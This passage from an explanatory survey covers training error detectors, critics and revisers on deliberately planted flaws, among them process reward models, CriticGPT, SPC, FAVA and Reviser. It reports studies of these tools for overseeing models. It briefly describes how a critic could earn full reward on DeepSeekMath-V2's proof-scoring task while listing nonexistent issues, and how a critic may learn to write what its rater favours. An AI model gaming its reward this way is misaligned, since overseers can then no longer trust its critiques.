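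ALBERT, a smaller successor from 2019, replaced this task with sentence-order prediction. The positive example is still two consecutive passages, but the negative is the same two passages in reverse order. Both contain the same words, so the network can't tell them apart by topic. Xu and colleagues applied the same principle to sentences.

Results on the Shuffle Test give no sign that next-sentence prediction helps a model learn about sentence order. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* reports that, without further training, the small version of BERT averaged 85.1%, while the small version of RoBERTa, which was never trained on next-sentence prediction, averaged 91.3%. RoBERTa also trained on far more text, so the gap doesn't show that the task did harm.

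### False alarms when flaws are rare

A detector that has learned to recognize flaws can still be of little use if flaws are rare. Guan and Huang trained UNION on equal numbers of sound and corrupted stories, but most of the texts a detector checks in practice may be sound.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of flawed texts and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 texts. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are flawed.

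| | Half are flawed | 5% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed texts | 500 | 50 |
| Flawed texts flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Sound texts flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 90% | 32% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but in the second, most of the texts it flags are sound. A reviser given every flagged text would rewrite 95 sound texts and 45 flawed ones. To restore 90% precision while still catching 90% of the flawed texts, the detector would have to flag only about 0.5% of the sound texts instead of 10%.

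Someone who knows how common flaws are can correct a detector's scores. A score of 90% from a detector trained on balanced data means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is flawed. If only 5% of texts are flawed, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 19, or 32%. The correction assumes that the original scores were accurate probabilities and that real flaws resemble the planted ones. It matters less when the detector is only used to pick the best of several answers, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

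### Finding the first wrong step

Many recent detectors judge reasoning one step at a time. They are called process reward models because their scores can serve as rewards in training, though developers also use them to choose among finished answers. Their training data must show which step first goes wrong. Labeling that step by hand is expensive, so many methods infer a step's quality from whether the final answer is correct.

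Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, obtained the label by corruption. They started with chains of simple logical deductions verified by a symbolic prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They then changed one step, using an error that matched the step's logical rule. For instance, if exactly one of A and B is true and A is false, then B must be true, but the corrupted step concludes that B is false. The prover recalculated all later steps from this false conclusion. For most error types, it also checked whether the corrupted conclusion followed from the earlier steps, and Chi and Wang discarded the example if it did. A language model then turned the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary sentences about the same characters and events.

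This method can catch errors that leave the final answer unchanged. In one example, the correct chain establishes that a baker called Monkey Buns makes animal-shaped pastries, then uses this to conclude that baking brings him joy. The corrupted chain includes the conclusion about joy without having established that he makes these pastries. Both chains end with the same correct statement, that he never took over the family bakery, so the corrupted chain would have been labeled sound if only its final answer had been checked.

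Chi and Wang fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 20,000 of these examples. Each model reads the chain up to a given step and scores the words "true" and "false". A ranking loss trains it to score valid steps higher than invalid ones. Every step after the first error counts as invalid, even if it follows correctly from the error.

In a test of the detectors, each original model wrote eight answers to every question in seven sets of reasoning problems, and a detector selected the answer whose weakest step scored highest. With Llama, average accuracy was 0.591, up from 0.528 when the untrained model selected the answers. With Qwen, it rose from 0.567 to 0.615. The best competing detectors reached 0.575 with Llama and 0.610 with Qwen, so the advantage over them was small, especially for Qwen.

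Chi and Wang's comparison of their detector with a simple majority vote among the eight answers is in doubt. They report an average of 0.574 for the vote with Llama, but the seven scores they list average 0.609, which would put the vote ahead of the detector. On one task, the vote's score of 0.720 exceeds the stated upper limit of 0.604 for any selection method, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong. The vote also beat the detector on three of the other six tasks.

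The detector also improved a little outside logic puzzles. On ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error, Llama's F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 out of 100 after training on 5,000 examples, and to 19.2 after training on 20,000. Qwen3-4B, a smaller reasoning model, scored about 80 on the same benchmark without any such training in experiments by Phan and colleagues, although the two tests may have differed.

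Chi and Wang also gave 100 of their corrupted chains to newer models. Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of the steps correctly and found the first error in 82.5% of the chains, while GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5%. They conclude that finding the first error is a different ability from judging steps, but accumulated mistakes could also explain the gap. If a model judges each step correctly 86.6% of the time, independently of the others, it will judge four in a row correctly only 56% of the time, which is close to GPT-5's result for a first error at the fourth step.

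The planted errors cover a narrow range. Three types of error that confuse logical connectives, such as "and" with "or", make up 54% of them. Another 6% are steps that correctly repeat an earlier result in the chain. Training on these repeated steps could teach a detector to penalise a model for checking its own work. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may miss many errors in open-ended reasoning, and that the method suits subjects with an explicit logical form.

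### Signals of error inside a model

A reasoning model may already contain a signal that something has gone wrong, even if its output never mentions an error. Phan and colleagues looked for such a signal in the models that had silently recovered from planted arithmetic errors. For each of 1,000 school word problems, they compared two runs that both ended in the right answer, one with correct working and one with a planted error. They recorded the network's internal vectors while it wrote the final answer, averaged them for each run, and subtracted the error-free run's average from that of the run with the error. They call the mean of these differences the critique vector, or critic vector.

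A simple classifier could use the model's internal vectors to distinguish almost perfectly between runs in which the model recovered from wrong working and runs that contained none. But it might have detected the wrong working rather than the model's recognition of it, so Phan and colleagues also tested it on runs in which the model had failed to recover. It classified 64% to 68% of these as recoveries, compared with nearly 99% or more of the real recoveries. They take the lower figure as evidence that the classifier responds to recovery, since it is not far from the 50% expected from random guessing. However, a classifier that responded only to recovery should rarely classify a failed run as a recovery, so this one seems to respond to the presence of an error as well.

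They then trained a new classifier to separate recovered runs from failed ones, all of which contained planted errors. On new school problems, it ranked a recovered run above a failed one about 89% to 99% of the time. The two groups no longer differ in whether the working contains a planted error, but they do differ in their final answers, which are correct in the recovered runs and wrong in the failed ones. Since the vectors come from the answer itself, the classifier may partly detect what the model wrote there.

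Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Phan and colleagues added the critique vector to the models' internal vectors as they worked on ProcessBench. Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points in all four models, and subtracting the vector lowered it by 1.5 to 4.2 points. Adding the vector for the word "wrong" instead had small and inconsistent effects. The critique vector therefore somewhat affects error detection, but part of its effect may be to make the models more likely to report errors whether or not they exist. In Qwen3-4B, adding it sometimes led the model to reject more correct solutions, which would be a problem wherever errors are rare.

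The effect was also small on problems with no planted errors. On a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 94.2% to 95.6% in one model and fell from 93.0% to 92.8% in another. Qwen3-4B improved from 57.7% to 62.9% on school word problems. However, it solved about 96% of such problems in another of the study's experiments, so something other than undetected errors probably lowered its starting score. Phan and colleagues suggest that a vector derived from simple arithmetic slips may not help much with harder problems, where a model more often fails because it lacks the necessary knowledge.

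## Training a model to write critiques from planted errors

A detector that gives the substituted Mara passage a score of 0.1 leaves the reader to work out what is wrong with it. A critic explains the problem: "The guard turns Mara away, yet she comes home with the keys." A person can check that sentence against the passage in seconds, and a reviser can act on it. Training a critic is harder than training a detector, whose score only has to match a label. The same flaw can have many equally good descriptions, and a fluent critique can describe a flaw that isn't there.

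### Two uses for the record

In fine-tuning, the model reads the damaged text and learns to produce a prepared critique. The record of the planted error can supply this target, but the raw record works poorly because it includes the original wording, which the critic never sees. For the Mara passage, the record would be "sentence 4: 'let her in' became 'turned her away'", and training on such targets would teach the model to guess. A better target points to a conflict that a reader can find in the damaged text. A person or a model has to write this target. In Wang and colleagues' Lean dataset, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an explanation for each error it planted.

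If a program can compute the right answer, it can also write the critique. Saunders and colleagues used such programs to produce 50,000 training critiques of their models' wrong answers to artificial tasks. For the wrong sum 505579 + 900050 = 1505629, the critique gives the position of the wrong digit and its correct value, 4. The models made these errors themselves, but the same method would work for planted errors.

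The record of the planted error can also serve as an answer key. The model writes several critiques of the damaged text, and a rater who has the record marks which ones name that error. The rater doesn't have to find the error, and the model can describe it in any words. Reinforcement learning then makes the better critiques more probable. The critiques are on-policy in this case, although the errors they describe are not.

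### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI used planted errors as an answer key for CriticGPT, a critic of computer code built on GPT-4. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe its training. They took programming questions from OpenAI's own training data, together with ChatGPT's answers, and kept the answers in which at least half the lines were Python. Most of the training data then went through these steps:

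1. A contractor edits an answer to insert subtle bugs and describes each one as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code and checks that it misses each bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. They rate each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it names the inserted bug, whether it misses other severe problems, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
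4. A reward model, which is a network that gives each critique a single score, learns to predict the overall rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule in step 2, but they found that the rule made bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to detect. They updated the critic in that step twice, so contractors had to fool ChatGPT for much of the data and an early version of CriticGPT for much of the rest.

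Planted bugs made the ratings more consistent. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of an ordinary low-rated answer was better. They agreed more when they had a description of a known bug, and they agreed most on whether a critique had mentioned that bug. Many ordinary answers also have no severe flaw, so a critic learns little from critiques of them.

### CriticGPT on planted and natural bugs

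McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on planted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made on its own and a rater had caught during ordinary work. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, as one would expect, since a person had already noticed them. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques, typically spending about 50 minutes on each.

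Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on natural bugs. Part of this drop may come from the distribution shift and part from people doing better on easier bugs. Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs, which OpenAI attributes partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems. Preference is an imperfect measure of accuracy because style also affects it, as McAleese and colleagues acknowledge.

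Larger models also miss fewer bugs. McAleese and colleagues extrapolated from models of several sizes and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT. They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on. On natural bugs, the same version of CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. It also wrote more cautious critiques and had received less training overall than ChatGPT.

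CriticGPT did better against a version of ChatGPT that McAleese and colleagues trained with a more similar setup, catching more of the natural bugs and making fewer false claims. They also trained critics only on ratings of unaltered code, and these did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The evidence for this is limited, because GPT-4 rather than people judged the critiques and the paper gives no figures. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model. If so, planted bugs may have helped mainly by making the ratings reliable, which would explain how they could improve performance on natural bugs they don't closely resemble.

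CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". McAleese and colleagues ran it on a large set of these answers, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of cases, the contractor found that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly.

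That comparison probably overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% appears to cover only answers the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% covers all answers in the check. If the critic had flagged one answer in four, the problems it found would also have affected 6% of all answers. Seeing a critique may also have made contractors more willing to lower a rating. Still, the result suggests that training on bugs in code can help a critic find overlooked problems in other kinds of text.

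Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy on hard competition problems. The contractors saw two solutions, one correct and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation for the task, since they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique for each solution.

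CriticGPT's developers name the difference between planted bugs and natural errors as a key limitation, and note that their code samples were short. Later work at OpenAI supports the second concern. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. They trained a newer reviewer that can read a project's whole codebase and run its programs.

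### Missed flaws and invented ones

A critic can catch more flaws by making more claims, but some of those claims will be wrong or trivial. In one example, CriticGPT critiqued a program that should only open files inside a folder called "/safedir". One comment correctly identified that the program checks only the beginning of the path, so a folder with a similar name could pass the check. Another objected that the program opens files only for reading, although the task didn't require anything else. A programmer has to check both comments to find out which one matters.

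Recall is the share of real flaws that a critic catches, and precision is the share of its claims that are correct. CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent problems than ChatGPT but more than people did. When flaws are rare, false claims make up a larger share of a critic's claims.

McAleese and colleagues used a search procedure to adjust the balance without training the critic again. Each critique consists of passages quoted from the code, with a comment on each. The search makes the critic start a quotation, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic add another quotation to each of those two, and repeats this until it has completed four rounds. The first round produces four critiques and each later round produces eight, for a total of 28. From these, the search selects the critique with the highest value of

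r + λn

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of quoted passages, and λ is a weight chosen in advance. Suppose one critique has a score of 2.0 and two quotations, and another has a score of 1.4 and five quotations. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the search selects the shorter critique. With λ = 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, so it selects the longer one.

McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two to five quotations. As λ rose, the critiques covered more of the real problems but also contained more invented ones. The 63% result on natural bugs comes from a setting that averaged four quotations. The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but could not make them as precise as CriticGPT's.

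People working with the critic achieved a better balance than the search alone: their critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented ones. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique often deleted comments and less often added their own. Saunders and colleagues had found little loss of accuracy when people wrote critiques with a model's help. On summaries with a planted flaw, labelers wrote an average of 0.96 valid critiques each with model suggestions and 0.62 without. The share of critiques that were valid was almost the same, at 71% with suggestions and 73% without.

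McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Trębacz and colleagues argue that it depends on the purpose. A critic that grades a model during training can afford to raise many false alarms, but programmers will stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth showing to a programmer if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

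For example, if catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20, the comment is worth showing when it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct.

A planted error helps more with recall than with precision. A rater can confirm that a critique caught the planted error, but can't assume that the critique's other claims are false, because the model's answer may also contain errors that nobody planted. CriticGPT's contractors had to judge those other claims themselves, and they agreed less often about nitpicks than about whether a critique had named the planted bug.

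Some rewards don't penalize a critic for inventing flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to list the issues in a mathematical proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the experts' score and s′ was the model's. The model could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if the issues it listed didn't exist.

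To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model to rate whether the listed issues were real and justified the score, and multiplied the critic's reward by that rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate. However, the same model's ratings were used for both the reward and the measurement, so the critic may partly have learned to write what that model rates highly. They used no planted errors, but planting one in each proof could provide a similar check for that known issue.

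### The gaps between generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders and colleagues compared how well the same model generates, discriminates (their word for detecting, as used here) and critiques. They measured each ability by the quality of the answer it leads to. Their test of whether a model detects flaws that it doesn't describe was part of this comparison.

| Ability | How to obtain the answer |
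|---|---|
| Generating (G) | The model writes one answer |
| Discriminating (D) | The model writes two answers, and its own score for flaws decides which to keep |
| Critiquing (C) | The model writes two answers and a critique of each, and people keep the answer with the less serious valid criticism |

The generator–discriminator gap is D − G, the generator–critique gap is C − G, and the critique–discriminator gap is D − C. One way to measure quality is the chosen answer's win rate against a single answer from the same model, with ties counting as half a win. If the win rate is 50% for G, 62% for D and 57% for C, the gaps are 12, 7 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

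Neither D nor C can exceed 75%. If the comparison is with the first of the two answers, a perfect judge picks that same answer half the time, which is a tie and counts as half a win. The other half of the time it picks the second answer because it is better, which is a full win. This gives ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

Comparing two answers to the same question avoids some problems with measuring a detector's accuracy directly. Larger models write fewer flawed answers, so their detectors are tested on a different mix of good and bad answers. A detector could also appear accurate by recognising which questions are difficult, without telling good answers from bad ones.

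A positive generator–discriminator gap means a model can improve its output by selecting among its own answers. A positive generator–critique gap means people can do the same with the help of its critiques. If the critique–discriminator gap is positive, the model's scores contain information about quality that its critiques don't convey. Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and for a logic task in which the model had to assign true or false to each variable to make a formula true. The gap was negative for addition and reading comprehension.

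When a model detects a flaw without naming it, a person has to trust the low score or search for the flaw unaided. The result is also harder to use in training, because people can't confirm a flaw that nobody has described. However, the gap between how well a model detects flaws and how well it names them is only a rough measure of what it leaves out. A detector may rely on cues unrelated to the flaw, and a critic can do well with low-confidence guesses because people reject the bad ones before they count.

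Planted errors allow a more direct test, because the researcher knows which flaw the critique should name. McAleese and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish altered code from sound code. Larger models did steadily better, but small ones did poorly, which suggests that the alterations left no obvious shortcut. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still named the planted bug about 54% of the time. A detector can therefore miss a flaw that a critic names, and a small or negative gap between detection and critique doesn't guarantee that the critiques include everything the model could recognise.

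### Planted errors after CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues proposed having models plant the bugs in future, since bugs planted this way might be closer to the errors that models make. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *SPC*, using two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy changes a correct step in a solution into a wrong one, and the other, the critic, judges whether the step is correct. If the critic catches the error, it receives a reward of +1 and the first copy receives −1. If the critic misses it, the rewards are reversed.

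Chen and colleagues also checked that each planted error made the solution fail. A separate model repeatedly completed the solution from the original step and from the altered one. They used the error only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step were correct and none from the altered step were. This removes harmless changes, but it also removes errors from which the model sometimes recovers.

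Chen and colleagues tested the critic on steps from ProcessBench, whose errors nobody had planted. The original model judged 62.8% of the steps correctly. Fine-tuning on critiques they had filtered with human labels raised this to 70.8%, and two rounds of the contest raised it to 77.7%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size, scored 75.2%.

Training the two models against each other improved the critic only when they were fairly evenly matched. After the first round, the error-planting model fooled the new critic just 13.2% of the time, and further training on examples collected against that critic lowered its accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got the 77.7% result by collecting the second round's examples against the original critic, which the same error-planting model fooled 32.5% of the time.

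This is good evidence that training on planted errors can help a critic detect natural ones. It is weaker evidence about written critiques, because both the reward and the test depend only on whether the critic judges the step correctly. A critic could invent its reason and still get the full score, as in Shao and colleagues' first design. Chen and colleagues did not run the same reinforcement learning on natural errors, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on using planted errors.

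Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that planted errors made a critic worse. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert errors into correct solutions, then critique and correct them, and they fine-tuned the model on the results. For comparison, they trained it on its critiques of other models' solutions, some of which were wrong. It wrote one set of these critiques with a correct solution to consult and another set without. The table shows how often each trained model successfully corrected a solution after critiquing it. None of the models had a correct solution to consult in the test.

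| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 53.0% |
| Critiques of planted errors | 49.0% |
| Critiques of other models' solutions | 55.1% |
| Critiques of other models' solutions, written with a correct solution at hand | 58.3% |

Tang and colleagues found that the planted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. Chen and colleagues rewarded errors that the critic missed, and OpenAI's contractors tested their errors against a critic. The difficulty of the errors may explain the opposite results, though the two studies also differed in model size and kind of training.

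Other recent critics learn from feedback that doesn't require planted errors. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies CriticGPT's heavy reliance on human-annotated critique data as an obstacle to larger-scale training. It instead rewards a critic when code revised with its help passes tests. *EnGRICH* (2026) keeps the idea of an answer key but derives its criteria for judging new critiques from critiques written by people. Trębacz and colleagues describe special training for OpenAI's newer reviewer but do not mention planted bugs.

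*ExecuCritic* (2026) also relies on running code. It reduced all seven types of error in its analysis, and errors involving imported software fell the most, by 34% in relative terms. But the method needs an automatic test for every training question, and tasks such as writing documentation or reorganising working code usually lack one. McAleese and colleagues had planted bugs to train critics for open-ended tasks that no program can grade.

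## Revision as a training task

A critique leaves the text as flawed as it was. A reviser has to fix it, and a corruption supplies the training pairs, with the damaged copy as the input and the original as the target. If q is the prompt, y the original text and ỹ the corrupted copy, training minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, ỹ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Training maximises the probability of the original, token by token, given the prompt and the corrupted copy. Constitutional AI also trains a model on revisions, but the model writes them itself after criticising its answers under written principles, so no known original exists.

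Most of the target is identical to the input. To restore the Mara passage in which the guard turns her away, a model has to change two of its 32 words, so returning the passage unchanged would still get the other 30 right. Once a model copies reliably, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from those two words.

### Reconstruction in pretraining

*BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used this objective to pretrain a network on 160 gigabytes of text. One half of the network reads the whole damaged document, and the other half writes the original from left to right, without a prompt. *BARThez* (2020), a French version, gives the loss as −Σᵢ log P(Xᵢ | n(Xᵢ)), where Xᵢ is a document and n is the function that corrupts it.

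Lewis and colleagues compared five corruptions by pretraining a small network on each and then fine-tuning it on several tasks. The table shows results for two of these tasks, answering questions about a paragraph (scored by F1 out of 100) and summarising news articles (scored by perplexity). Perplexity is e raised to the average −log p per token, so lower is better.

| Corruption | What the network has to work out | Questions (F1) | News summaries (perplexity) |
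|---|---|---|---|
| Masking single tokens | Which token is missing | 90.4 | 6.10 |
| Deleting single tokens | Which token is missing, and where | 90.4 | 5.87 |
| Infilling: one mask replaces a run of tokens | Which tokens are missing, and how many | 90.8 | 5.83 |
| Shuffling the sentences | The original order | 85.4 | 7.89 |
| Rotating the document to start at a random token | Where it began | 77.2 | 10.59 |
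| Infilling and shuffling | All of the above except the beginning of a rotated text | 90.8 | 5.41 |

Shuffling did poorly by itself, probably because a shuffled document still contains every word of the original, so the network gets little practice in choosing words. Adding it to infilling improved the news summaries but made almost no difference on a second summarisation task, where perplexity was 6.62 with shuffling and 6.61 without. Lewis and colleagues still masked 30% of the tokens and shuffled all the sentences for their large model, because they expected a bigger network to learn more from shuffling. *BioBART* (2022), which continued BART's pretraining on biomedical text, reports better performance without shuffling. The case for sentence shuffling as a pretraining task is therefore weak, although none of these experiments tested whether it makes a network better at repairing disordered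 text.

The reconstruction task that Guan and Huang gave UNION is limited partly by its design. UNION predicts all positions at once, so if a corruption repeats two words, every later word shifts two places, and the network has to predict a word different from the input word at almost every position after that. This helps explain why UNION restored single words better than whole sentences. BART avoids this problem because it writes the repaired text from the beginning. Whether UNION changed a story at all correlated only weakly (0.20) with people's ratings of the story.

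### What the damaged text still contains

A reader can usually put a shuffled passage about Mara back in order. "She" has to come after a name, the guard can only let Mara in once she has walked back to the office, and she can't be home with the keys before she has fetched them. The text contains evidence of the correct order, so a model can lower its loss by following the story.

Now suppose the corruption changes "nine" to "six". "She was home with the keys by six" fits the story just as well. The passage contains no evidence of the original hour, or even of a change, but the loss still favours "nine" over every other answer. A model can do no better than learn how often each hour appears in such stories. If the eleven other hours are equally likely to be the original, the model's average loss on that word can't fall below ln 11, or about 2.40, and its guess will be right one time in eleven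 on average. A reviser trained on many such examples learns to replace one plausible hour with another and present the result as a correction.

Training rewards the model for guessing when a corruption removes the information needed to restore the original text. Lewis and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the corruption removes all information about the original and reconstruction becomes ordinary language modelling. Changing a single name, date or price causes the same problem at one point in the text, and these are the details readers are least able to check.

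One solution is to plant only errors that the reviser can correct from the text alone. Another is to have the reviser flag an unsupported claim without replacing it, as Tan and colleagues did with invented statements about company finances. A more ambitious solution is to supply the missing information.

### Giving the reviser a source

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, trained a reviser called FAVA that reads reference documents along with the flawed text. They made most of its training examples in four steps:

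1. ChatGPT rewrites a Wikipedia passage in another genre, such as a blog article or a tweet.
2. ChatGPT or GPT-4 inserts errors of six types, one type after another, and tags every change. The types are wrong entities, wrong relations, sentences that contradict the source, invented things, subjective claims and unverifiable claims.
3. A program derives the flawed input and the target from the tagged text, much as Tan and colleagues later did. The target marks each wrong phrase for deletion, names the type of error and gives the correction where one exists.
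4. A retrieval system finds four related Wikipedia paragraphs, and a program mixes them in random order with the original passage.

FAVA then learns to produce the tagged target from the flawed text and the five documents. If one document says that Mara came home at nine, FAVA can now change "six" to "nine" without guessing, but it has to find the relevant sentence and detect the conflict.

To build FAVA, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-Chat 7B on about 35,000 examples, which cost about $3,000 to generate. The Wikipedia examples had 3.1 planted errors on average. At inference, FAVA receives the retrieval system's five top-ranked Wikipedia paragraphs. Its F1 scores for finding and classifying errors were 48.1 and 47.2 out of 100 on answers from two other language models. ChatGPT scored 24.4 and 27.8 with retrieved documents, and GPT-4 scored 34.2 and 42.5 without them.

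To test the repairs, Mishra and colleagues had FAVA and several prompted models edit biographies. They scored the results with FActScore, which splits a biography into individual claims and measures the percentage that Wikipedia supports.

| Editor | Biographies by ChatGPT | By Alpaca 13B | By Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT | 58.6 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT with documents | 62.7 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
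| Llama2-Chat 13B with documents | 58.7 | 48.6 | 32.2 |
| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 | 43.2 |

FAVA improved all three sets, while ChatGPT made its own biographies less accurate even with documents to consult. Training on planted errors clearly helped here, even though the errors in these biographies were made by language models unprompted. But FAVA was editing other models' text, so this doesn't test whether a model can repair its own errors. The score also measures only the share of claims that are supported, so an editor can raise it by deleting doubtful claims without restoring any correct facts.

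FAVA's gains depended heavily on the retrieved documents. In a separate test on the Alpaca 13B biographies, it gained 1.7 points with one document, 4.5 with five, and 7.6 when the five included the introduction to the subject's own Wikipedia article. In training, the original passage was always provided, so FAVA had little training on failed searches. Mishra and colleagues also found that it had limited ability to recognise invented and unverifiable claims, because establishing that no source supports a claim often takes many more than five documents.

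FAVA has to reproduce the whole passage to insert its tags, and one copying error can corrupt the rest of the text. *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to image descriptions but leaves the copying to a fixed program. One model lists the incorrect phrases, the program tags them in the text, and a second model reviews each one and suggests a replacement. ZINA outperformed GPT-4o at both detection and editing.

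Wada and colleagues also planted errors that depend on each other. If a model's description of a picture includes apples that are not there, it may then give their location, and correcting only the first phrase leaves the second wrong. The researchers generated 20,000 such examples and compared the planted errors with real ones. Wrong colours, sizes and other attributes made up 31.1% of the real errors but 15.8% of the planted ones, while wrong names of people and places were more than twice as common among the planted errors.

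### When the model writes the error itself

In the methods described so far, the planted error is in the input. Fine-tuning normally leaves the input out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write the error. FAVA's output does repeat the wrong words, but only as copies inside a deletion mark. But to train a model to correct itself in the middle of writing, the training text must contain an error in the model's own output.

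In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained models of 100 million and 300 million parameters to write with a cursor. At each step, the model inserts a token, moves the cursor, deletes the token to the left of the cursor, or stops. To teach deletion, Diab inserted a wrong token before 5% of the tokens in the training text, copying each wrong token from at most four positions away. The training sequence contains the wrong token, then a deletion, then the right token. In the Mara passage, this could be "The guard let her home", a deletion, and then "in". Diab describes this as a small-scale version of earlier methods, some of which insert wrong steps and their corrections into reasoning.

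If aₜ is the action at step t, the loss is

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a planted wrong token and 1 for every other action that counts in training. This is called masking the loss. Without it, training would make "home" more probable after "The guard let her", and the model would learn to make mistakes so that it could correct them. With the mask, "home" is still part of the history that the model reads. The model learns only what to do next, which is to delete it and write "in".

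The experiments support masking less strongly than the reasoning does. Texts from the 100-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 25.6 with the mask and 28.5 without it, as measured by GPT-2. But when Diab repeated the masked run, the perplexity was 27.5, so much of the difference could be due to chance. The models' tendency to delete errors was almost the same with and without the mask.

To see what the models had learned, Diab placed one token in the text as if the model had just generated it, then measured the probability that the model would delete it.

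| Token just typed | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|
| Repeat of the token before it | 0.85–0.87 |
| Token from nearby in the text, as in training | 0.51–0.53 |
| Random token | 0.14–0.19 |
| Plausible substitute written by GPT-2 | 0.05 |
| Correct token | 0.04 |

The models caught repetitions and the kind of error they were trained on, but treated plausible wrong words almost exactly like correct ones. A language model's own errors are mostly plausible words, so this result is discouraging for training on such simple planted errors. Diab also trained models on wrong tokens chosen by GPT-2, but these models learned little about deleting errors of any kind. Much larger models might do better because they have more knowledge for judging whether a plausible word is right.

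### Editing text that was already sound

If every training input has a flaw, a reviser learns that there is always something to change. It may change "nine" to another hour in the original Mara passage, because leaving a passage unchanged was never the right answer in training. The usual remedy is to include some texts without flaws and use each text as its own target, as Guan and Huang did in UNION's reconstruction task. Diab also included unchanged texts when he trained Reviser-Edit, a version of Reviser that starts from a finished draft and should stop without editing when given one of these texts.

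The amount of damage in the training data also matters. Diab varied the share of tokens with a planted error before them, using the 100-million-parameter model:

| Share of tokens with a planted error | Probability of deleting a repeated token | Probability of deleting a correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Training on more errors made the model better at deleting them, but also made it delete correct tokens more often. These wrong deletions matter most when errors are rare, because most tokens are then correct.

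A direct way to measure over-editing is to give a reviser a finished text and check whether it returns the text unchanged. Diab ran this test on two collections of edited sentences, IteraTeR and CoEdIT. For comparison, he trained an ordinary model of the same size on the same examples to rewrite each text from left to right.

| Model | IteraTeR, returned unchanged | CoEdIT, returned unchanged |
|---|---|---|
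| Reviser-Edit, 300M | 4% | 33% |
| Ordinary rewriter, 300M | 26% | 48% |
| SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, prompted | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, prompted | 0% | 1% |

Both of Diab's models altered more than half of the finished texts, even though their training data included unchanged examples. These figures somewhat overstate the problem because the models received the original editing instruction again. Some CoEdIT instructions ask for a paraphrase, so returning the text unchanged would be wrong in those cases.

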